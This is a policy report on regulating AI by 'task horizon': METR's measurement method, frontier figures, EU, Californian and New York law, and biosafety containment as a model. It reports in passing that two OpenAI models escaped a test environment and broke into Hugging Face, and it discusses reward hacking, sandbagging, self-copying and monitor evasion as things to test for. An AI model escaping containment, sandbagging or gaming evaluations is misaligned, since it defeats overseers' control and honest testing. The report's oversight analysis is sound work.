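# Legal duties that rise with AI task horizons

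## What a task-horizon ladder is

A task-horizon ladder is a proposed design for AI law in which a developer's duties grow as its systems become able to finish longer tasks, measured by the time a skilled human would need. For example, a developer might only have to notify a regulator when its system can do an hour's work. At a day's work it would have to test the system before release, at a week's work it would need a licence, and at a month's work it would have to stop. As of December 2026, no known law or bill contains the whole ladder, but parts of it have precedents. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, biosafety rules grade laboratories by the danger of what they handle, and nuclear regulators license power plants in stages.

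The argument for measuring AI capability by task length is that the worst uses of AI would be long projects with many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, an AI system that develops chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on its own and one that copies itself and adapts outside human control. A system that can't stay on track for more than twenty minutes is unlikely to do either. Kwa and colleagues add that many leading developers have already promised to match their safety measures to measured capabilities. A ladder would write that kind of promise into law and use a single number as the measure of capability. However, that number comes almost entirely from software tasks, and a system could be dangerous at other kinds of task.

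### How METR measures a task horizon

The method for measuring task horizons comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR uses the term "time horizon"; "task horizon" means the same thing and is a little harder to misread. To measure it, METR times people on a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics chip.

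To learn how long each task takes people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as fast as they could. The 2025 study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

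METR then tests AI agents on the tasks. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its successive steps. In the 2025 study, each agent attempted each task about eight times; METR now runs each agent six times per task. It scores each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR bases the pass mark on human performance. On the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, for example, an agent must match the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check for reward hacks, runs in which the agent gets the score without doing the work.

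For each agent, METR now has a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate beside each one. Success falls as human time rises, and METR fits this curve to the fall:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- *p* is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- *t* is the task's length, in human time.
- *h* is the agent's task horizon, which the fit has to find.
- *β* is the steepness of the fall, which the fit also finds, separately for each agent.
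- *σ* is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

When a task's length *t* equals the agent's horizon *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Taking five as typical gives a *β* of about 0.86. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on an eight-hour task, 50% on a 40-hour task, and about 23% on a 167-hour task, which is a working month. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a legal threshold at 40 hours would not mark a sudden drop.

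METR's formula also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so longer tasks in that range were barely harder for AIs. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This is mildly good news for a ladder whose first line is at one hour, since the flat stretch lies below it.

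### What the number does not mean

METR explains on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its current figures, that a horizon measures difficulty and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. Many people misread the horizon as the time a system can run unsupervised, but an agent left running for three days has not shown a three-day horizon.

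Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A bill worded in hours of autonomous operation would therefore cover different systems from one worded in task horizons, and a drafter could easily write the first while meaning the second.

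A one-week task horizon refers to work that would take a capable newcomer a week. METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelancer who knows little about the project. Insiders can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

A 50% horizon describes an average over a set of tasks, and a system's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks used to measure horizons have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR expects a single system's horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across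 all economically valuable work.

### Where the frontier stands

In 2019, the best model that METR later measured, OpenAI's GPT-2, had a task horizon of two seconds. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that December at 4 hours 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that figure literally because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

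These figures depend on the version of the test. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, and the estimates rose to 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though the models had not changed. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake. By October the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4.9 hours, according to the reading of METR's data file in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

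Then METR began to run out of hard tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and by February the best agents could do almost everything even in the enlarged set. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the next six months, its public chart could not show whether any model had reached a 40-hour horizon.

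*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news outlet The Information and reports the update's main result: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes a little over four doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take about fifteen months, which matches the time between those dates. The match is only rough evidence, because the two figures come from different task sets.

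Growth has also sped up. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. On the 228-task set, METR measured 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treats its human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case. Even forecasters at METR have underestimated the growth. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. The November result is already about 40 hours.

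Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, which says that METR's update added far longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one of these, the models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A week-long horizon thus applies to work whose success a computer can check, and the developer of such a system may still be unable to trust it to spend an afternoon deciding what to work on.

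### The bands and an illustrative ladder

Horizons vary continuously, so a law based on them needs cutoffs. The rest of this report uses four bands, and the law would treat all horizons within a band alike. The hour band runs from 1 to under 8 human working hours, the workday band from 8 to under 40, the week band from 40 to under 167, and the month band from 167 upward. Eight hours is an ordinary working day, 40 hours is an ordinary working week, and Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours in a month. All four bands use the 50% horizon.

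*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework by Meta researchers for people who design AI agents, includes a similar scale with five tiers of task complexity. It uses human working time, an idea taken from Kwa and colleagues, and puts the boundaries at a minute, an hour, a day and a week. A coding agent in the lowest tier can format a block of code. One in the third tier, from an hour to a day, can build a basic web application with user logins, and one in the top tier, above a week, can design, write and test a full software product. To reach a tier, an agent must also do well on all the lower ones. Meta's top tier covers the week and month bands combined.

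ADEPTS is meant to give designers, engineers and policy reviewers a common vocabulary. It imposes no legal duties, so it creates no new obligations for a company whose agent moves from the third tier to the fourth. It requires an agent to score "appropriately high" on suitable benchmarks without naming a success rate, and that would be too loose for a statute. Still, it shows that people in the field find bands of human working time natural to use even when they have no regulatory purpose in mind.

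A legislator turns bands into a ladder by attaching duties to each band. A band together with its duties is a rung. The table shows an example ladder made up for this reference, which no legislature has proposed in this form.

| Band | 50% task horizon | Duty on the illustrative ladder | Public models METR has placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1 to under 8 hours | Notify: the developer tells a regulator about the system | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
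| Workday | 8 to under 40 hours | Test: the system goes through safety tests before deployment | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Week | 40 to under 167 hours | License: the developer needs a regulator's permission | GPT-6 Astra, at about the lower edge |
| Month | 167 hours and over | Halt: the developer stops | None so far |

The duties accumulate as a system's task horizon grows, so a developer at the week band has to notify, test and hold a licence. The best public models of late 2026 sit at or near the licence rung. If a legislature had passed this ladder in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, the leading developers would have started on the bottom rung and would now be applying for licences. If one passed it today, the notification and testing rungs would apply mainly to companies behind the frontier, and the leaders would go straight to licensing, the regulator's hardest job short of a halt. Each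 band spans only two to three doublings, so at the present pace a system's successors would cross one in well under a year.

### What a ladder has to settle

The table leaves out most of what a working law would need, starting with a precise trigger, the measured fact that makes a duty apply. A law that set the trigger at "a task horizon of 40 hours" would also have to specify the success rate, the set of tasks and the version of the test. The choice of success rate alone can move a system by a whole rung. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter than 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about eight hours, and a law based on the 80% figure would put it at the bottom of the workday band. A legislator worried about what a system might occasionally manage to do will prefer the 50% figure, while one concerned with the tasks people will actually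 give it will prefer the 80% figure.

The law must say when the duty applies as well as what it requires. METR can only measure a system that exists, so the law can use a measured horizon to decide whether a developer may release a model or use it internally (for work inside the company, before or without public release), but not whether the developer may train it. A licence to train would have to rest on a forecast of the horizon, and the record of such forecasts in 2026 is poor.

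A task-horizon ladder must specify which company owes each duty, because a horizon belongs to an agent, which is a model plus a scaffold, and one company may train the model while another builds the scaffold. When METR moved its tests from one software framework to another, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old one. The effect on their horizons was small, a matter of minutes, but a customer's better scaffold could still raise a model's horizon past a boundary if it was already close.

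A task-horizon ladder also needs someone to measure the horizons. At present METR does this as a research project with no legal standing. An evaluation involves roughly a thousand runs and usually takes one to two weeks or more. METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public, and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable systems. In the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published figure. A ladder that relied on METR's chart would have missed those three models and every model used only internally. The alternatives are to require developers to measure their own systems, to have a regulator do it, or to accredit outside evaluators and give them a right of access.

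A ladder also needs a way to lower a developer's duties, because horizon estimates can fall. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a better measurement puts a system back under a threshold, its developer will want its old duties back. The law can allow for this by treating a horizon above the threshold as a rebuttable presumption, which stands unless the developer proves otherwise. The thresholds may also need to move. A two-hour horizon was the longest in the world in the summer of 2025 and is now unremarkable, so a notification rule that never changed would flood the regulator with notices about ordinary software. At the top rung, a developer that has stopped work cannot produce a new model to show that conditions have changed, so the law would have to name who may lift the halt and on what evidence.

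## Notification and testing, on the model of the EU AI Act

The two lower rungs of the illustrative ladder only require a developer to submit information: a notice at the hour band and safety-test results at the workday band. The developer does not need the regulator's approval. The best argument for starting here is that mistakes do little harm. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which touches three bands, so a law based on horizons will sometimes put a system on the wrong rung. A developer loses some staff time if the mistake leads to an unnecessary form, but loses the product if it leads to an unnecessary halt.

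Suppose that a fraction *p* of the systems above a trigger are dangerous enough to justify a duty. Let *B* be the net benefit of imposing the duty on a dangerous system, and *C* the cost of imposing it on a harmless one. The duty does more good than harm when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). A light duty, for which *C* is small relative to *B*, can therefore be justified even if the trigger catches many harmless systems. If *C* is a hundredth of *B*, the duty is worthwhile even when only about one flagged system in a hundred is dangerous, but if *C* equals *B*, more than half must be.

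Light duties also help the regulator learn its job. Under a notification rule, it would learn about models missing from METR's public chart. Officials who had read two years of test reports would also be better prepared to run a licensing scheme than officials who had to learn while companies waited for an answer.

All of this assumes that *B* is more than trivial. Critics of disclosure laws doubt that, because a notice does not prevent a release. The EU AI Act has required notification and testing for the most advanced models since August 2025, so it is the best place to check whether the critics are right.

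### Tiers by use, and a separate track for general-purpose models

The Act has two systems of classification. The better-known one sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels in its answers to common questions:

- **Prohibited.** Nobody may use AI for certain kinds of social scoring, or to detect employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.
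- **High-risk.** Examples are systems for border control and law enforcement. The provider must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market.
- **Transparency.** Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI, and deepfakes need labels.
- **Minimal.** The Act imposes no duties. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would be in this group.

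These tiers do not depend on task horizons. An agent that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if each ranking takes a few seconds, while an agent that can do a week of programming may be subject to no duties under this half of the Act.

The high-risk rules are also late. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law has moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervisory bodies. A ladder could easily face the same delays, because a duty to test means little until someone has defined what counts as a test.

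The Act also covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train and can generate language, images or video. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

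Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's recitals define high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

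The procedure that follows is in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Since developers have to allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large training run begins.
2. The provider may send arguments with its notice that this particular model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It can show, for example, that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. Pointing to safeguards generally doesn't work, because the Commission looks at the risk a model presents without them.
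3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. The extra duties apply in the meantime, and they end only if it accepts.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.
5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

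The Act already contains a trigger based on training compute, a short notification deadline, a rebuttable presumption and a testing duty. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, considers training compute a poor guide to agents that do much of their reasoning after training.

### How a task horizon could enter the Act

The Commission could take account of a task horizon under the current law. When it designates a model, it applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* sets out in full. One of them is "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's guidance is that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Officials could therefore give a 20-hour horizon as a reason for designating a model trained with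 less than 10^25 operations. But they would have to do this one model at a time and weigh the horizon with everything else.

The Commission could make the rule more predictable by amending Annex XIII to name the 50% task horizon and the test that measures it. It could do this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the main law empowers it to adopt. Developers would then know what officials would look at, but no duty would follow automatically from a given number.

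An automatic duty would need a change under Article 51, which directs the Commission to update the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. A delegated act might presume that a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours or more has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. The rest of the procedure could stay the same. The provider would have two weeks from the measurement to notify the Commission, and could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is good at programming but mediocre at other tasks. A company could challenge the delegated act in court, since the power to adjust the existing thresholds and add benchmarks may not include a power to create a second presumption. In its defense, the Commission could cite recital 111 of the AI Act, which calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. The Commission is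 reviewing that threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Even with a valid delegated act, the Act would fit a ladder poorly in some ways. The Act compares models with one another, while a ladder uses fixed lengths of time. A model with a two-hour horizon might meet the Act's test in 2025 but not in 2026, because the frontier had advanced, yet it would stay in the ladder's hour band. The relative test keeps the list of regulated models short, but a dangerous ability could stop being regulated just because many models have it.

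The Act also has only one tier for systemic risk, so notification, evaluation and security duties all apply at once. Adding a tier that required only notification would take new legislation from the European Parliament and the member states.

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's duties only if the change is significant, and the usual sign of that is using more than a third of the original training compute. A customer who lifts an agent into a higher band with a better scaffold uses no training compute, and so might never become a provider. The Commission also treats every version that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. The horizon might therefore rise several times over between versions without requiring a new notification, although the provider would still have to reassess the risks.

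The last difficulty is that notice would come later under a horizon trigger alone than under the Act's compute trigger, because a developer has no horizon to report until there is a model to test. Keeping both triggers would solve this, since developers would give early notice based on planned compute, and the measured horizon would determine whether heavier duties apply.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

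Article 55 has only a few lines on evaluation. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and companies may sign. A provider that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other adequate way. The safety part of the Code is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Each company that signs writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk. The framework must define measurable tiers of capability for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

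The Code's risk tiers are the closest thing in EU law to duties that rise in steps, and a company could already define its tiers by task horizon. The Code lists the ability to operate autonomously, plan over long horizons and automate AI research among the possible sources of risk. For loss of control, a company could set tiers at 8, 40 and 167 hours, with stronger safeguards at each. But each company sets its own tiers, so a model with a 40-hour task horizon might trigger extra precautions at one developer and none at another.

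During development, signatories run quick evaluations at trigger points of their own choosing, such as a date, an amount of compute or a stage of training. Before release they must carry out a full assessment. The Code's standards for that assessment are fairly specific:

- Evaluators should have enough time, and for most risks at least 20 business days is appropriate.
- They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that a refusal does not hide an ability.
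- They should give the model tools and scaffolding at least as good as those that relevant attackers or expected users would have.
- They should guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.
- Independent outside evaluators should take part, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

The company then sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions it no longer would. The report includes the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months unless little has changed. The deadline for reporting a serious incident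 runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement: two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The experts who chaired the drafting were unhappy with the compute threshold. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Among other remedies, they urged the Commission to explore thresholds based on capability.

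### The enforcement record so far

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

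The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine or recall is publicly known as of early December.

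Staffing is the obvious weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100. By October the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

A case from July 2026 suggests that reporting duties do not always keep regulators informed. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, as 高 reports. The break-in happened before the Commission could impose fines, so it may be weak evidence of how companies will behave now. But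 it shows that a model can do damage during testing, before release, when the Act is weak. Internal use counts as putting a model on the market at least when it is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects people's rights in the EU. The Act does not cover a model that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

### California, New York and METR's advice

Two American states have passed disclosure laws for the largest developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to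 the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also covers companies' internal use of models more fully than the EU's, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Its deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As signed, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

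Neither state requires a regulator to approve a model before release or uses task horizons. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows several tiers of thresholds. As with the EU's Code, one developer could choose a task horizon as its threshold while its competitors choose something else.

METR had already proposed a scheme with more steps. Its letter to the US government, *Response to Request for Information* (2025), advised officials to prepare three kinds of intervention in case they became necessary. Developers would report training runs and deployments above some threshold of scale. Outsiders would review developers' plans for public safety and national security, also above a threshold of scale. Above some threshold of capability, developers would need heightened information security and other controls.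 METR expected the security requirements to cover fewer models than the reporting rule. It also thought the government might need to review systems before developers built them if tests suggested that a serious risk was imminent.

This resembles the lower half of a task-horizon ladder. METR opened the same letter with its finding that task horizons were growing fast, but it did not propose a horizon as the legal trigger. It asked for formal standards on how and when to measure several capabilities, including "long-horizon autonomy". That order was natural in March 2025, because the standard had to come before the threshold. There is now much less time to write the standard. METR wrote that its trend implied month-long tasks within five years, and twenty months later the best models had reached week-long tasks.

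### What a developer would file and test

Combining these precedents gives a fairly concrete picture of the two lower rungs. At the hour rung, a developer whose system had a measured 50% horizon of at least one hour would send the regulator a notice within two weeks. It would contain:

- the name of the model, the scaffold that the developer used in the test, and any earlier model from which it derives
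- the 50% and 80% horizons, with confidence intervals and the version of the task set
- the compute that went into training
- the planned release date, and any internal use that has already begun
- a forecast of when the developer expects to have a system in the workday band
- any argument that the horizon gives a misleading picture of this system

A serious developer already has most of this information. The main burden would fall on the regulator, because one-hour horizons are now common. The Code lets a company skip parts of the process for a model that is no more capable or risky than one it has already assessed. A ladder could likewise exempt a model whose horizon is no longer than that of an earlier model from the same developer. It could also exempt companies that only build products on someone else's system.

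At the workday rung, the developer would have to test the system before releasing it or putting it to regular internal use. The horizon would trigger the tests but could not replace them, because a system that can do a day's programming may be useless to someone trying to grow a virus, while one with a shorter horizon may be quite helpful. The developer would therefore test separately for each of the Code's four risks. For biological weapons, this might be what METR calls a human uplift experiment, in which one group attempts steps of a dangerous task with the AI system, another group uses only ordinary tools such as search engines, and evaluators compare the results. For loss of control, evaluators might test whether the system could copy itself to another computer or avoid monitoring.

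The report would follow the EU's Model Report, with outside evaluators' findings attached. Companies could base the accompanying framework on METR's (2025) free template, which is written for the Code and covers risk tiers, timelines, mitigations and evaluation standards.

The Code's timetable would need changing. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best horizon grows by about a fifth in twenty business days, which is tolerable. Six months between reports is too long, because the best horizon would more than triple, and the horizon of a developer's newest version could go from 8 hours to about 25. It would be better to require a new report whenever a system's horizon had doubled since the last one.

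Even a good report would not prove that a system was safe. METR wrote in its letter that it is not generally possible to put a meaningful limit on the harm an advanced AI system could cause, especially if the system is trying to defeat the tests. It also warned against holding up plainly harmless systems, which delays their benefits. For both reasons, the workday rung makes more sense as a way to find specific dangers than as a way to certify safety.

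### Whether disclosure stops anything

The objection to both rungs is that a developer can file every document on time and still release a dangerous system. The EU's Code is open to this criticism because companies set their own risk tiers and decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release, but if the Office believes they are acting in good faith, they can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials may well still be reviewing the evidence after the public has started using the model.

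Disclosure gives the regulator grounds to act. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or that it reduce a risk where the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can't use those powers well if it doesn't know what the model can do. A signatory to the Code also promises not to go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, so once it has written down a tier and then crossed it, officials have a definite commitment to hold it to. In the earlier inequality, most of *B* comes from what the regulator can do with the information. A state that required the same reports but had no power to restrict a model would get much less benefit for the same cost.

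I find this reply convincing for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off.

It is much weaker for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download, because a recall cannot reach copies on other people's computers. It fails in the same way if someone steals the weights. This hardly matters at the hour band, because systems with horizons of a few hours have been in public use since 2025. It matters more at the workday band, especially for open models.

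A legislator could deal with this by moving the deadline, so that the developer files its test report 20 business days before release and can then go ahead unless the regulator has objected. This is still lighter than a licence, because the regulator does not have to approve the release. It also depends on having enough staff to read the reports. If a unit of 36 people receives more than it can read in four weeks, some systems will be released before anyone has read their reports, and a release of downloadable weights cannot be undone.

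## Containment conditions, on the model of biosafety levels

A rung can also set conditions on how a developer keeps and runs a system. The developer could keep training, testing and selling the system as long as its security and controls matched what the system could do. On the illustrative ladder, these conditions would apply alongside the safety tests at the workday rung and become terms of the licence at the week rung. They would also apply before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a rule about releases would not have covered them, though a rule about test environments might have.

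Containment also makes measurement errors matter less. If the confidence interval for a system's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, its developer can adopt the stricter controls and keep working while people argue about the true figure. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) writes that such rules also raise the priority of security, which executives tend to treat as a useful extra to the core business of model development until weak security can delay the next model. Painter, who directs policy at METR, has seen companies with these rules put more people and attention into security than they otherwise would have. This is one adviser's impression, but the incentive is plausible.

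### What each biosafety level adds

Biologists have worked under graded containment for decades. The American handbook is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, produced by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It describes four biosafety levels (BSLs), each of which adds requirements to those of the level below. The table mostly follows *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

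| Level | Suitable work | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing, no food or drink, care with needles, a safety manual | Gloves and other protective clothing as needed | A door, a sink, adequate lighting |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme | A biosafety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure) for work that may splash or create airborne droplets | Self-closing doors |
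| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Controlled access; live material leaves only inside two containers | A cabinet for all open live material, respirators as needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inward, yearly tests |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal infections with no vaccine or treatment | Staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out; daily checks of containment | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

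A laboratory's biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. Under the sixth edition's method, staff identify the hazards of the microbe, then those of the procedure, and then choose a level and any extra precautions. They review the choice with a biosafety professional and usually a committee, check that people have the necessary skills and that the equipment works, and revisit the assessment regularly.

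HIV, for example, is a dangerous virus, but hospital laboratories test infected blood at BSL-2, and BSL-3 is for growing the virus in large volumes or concentrating it. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that most clinical laboratories that may handle blood are BSL-2.

Biosafety levels apply to laboratories, but they are easily confused with the four risk groups into which biologists sort microbes. According to a draft of the World Health Organization's 2020 laboratory manual, WHO found that its earlier editions had led people to believe that a microbe's risk group by itself determined the laboratory's level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. The 2020 edition stopped using the four levels as its organising scheme. It sets core requirements for every laboratory, adds heightened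 controls where a risk assessment calls for them, and keeps maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

Two careful assessors relying on judgement may reach different answers. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* offers a compromise, a matrix that combines the microbe's risk group with the risk of the procedure. A group 2 microbe goes to BSL-2 for low- and moderate-risk procedures and to enhanced BSL-2 for high-risk ones. A group 3 microbe normally goes to BSL-3, but can go to enhanced BSL-2 if the procedure is low-risk and the laboratory meets four further conditions. A group 4 microbe always goes to BSL-4.

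An AI law could copy this matrix, with horizon bands on one axis and a system's permissions on the other. A system with a 30-hour horizon that writes code in a sealed environment might need only the workday controls. If its developer lets it change the company's own training software, the week controls would make more sense.

### The binding layer

The CDC handbook is advisory. Its foreword states that it was not intended as a regulatory document, although some people use it as one, and that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

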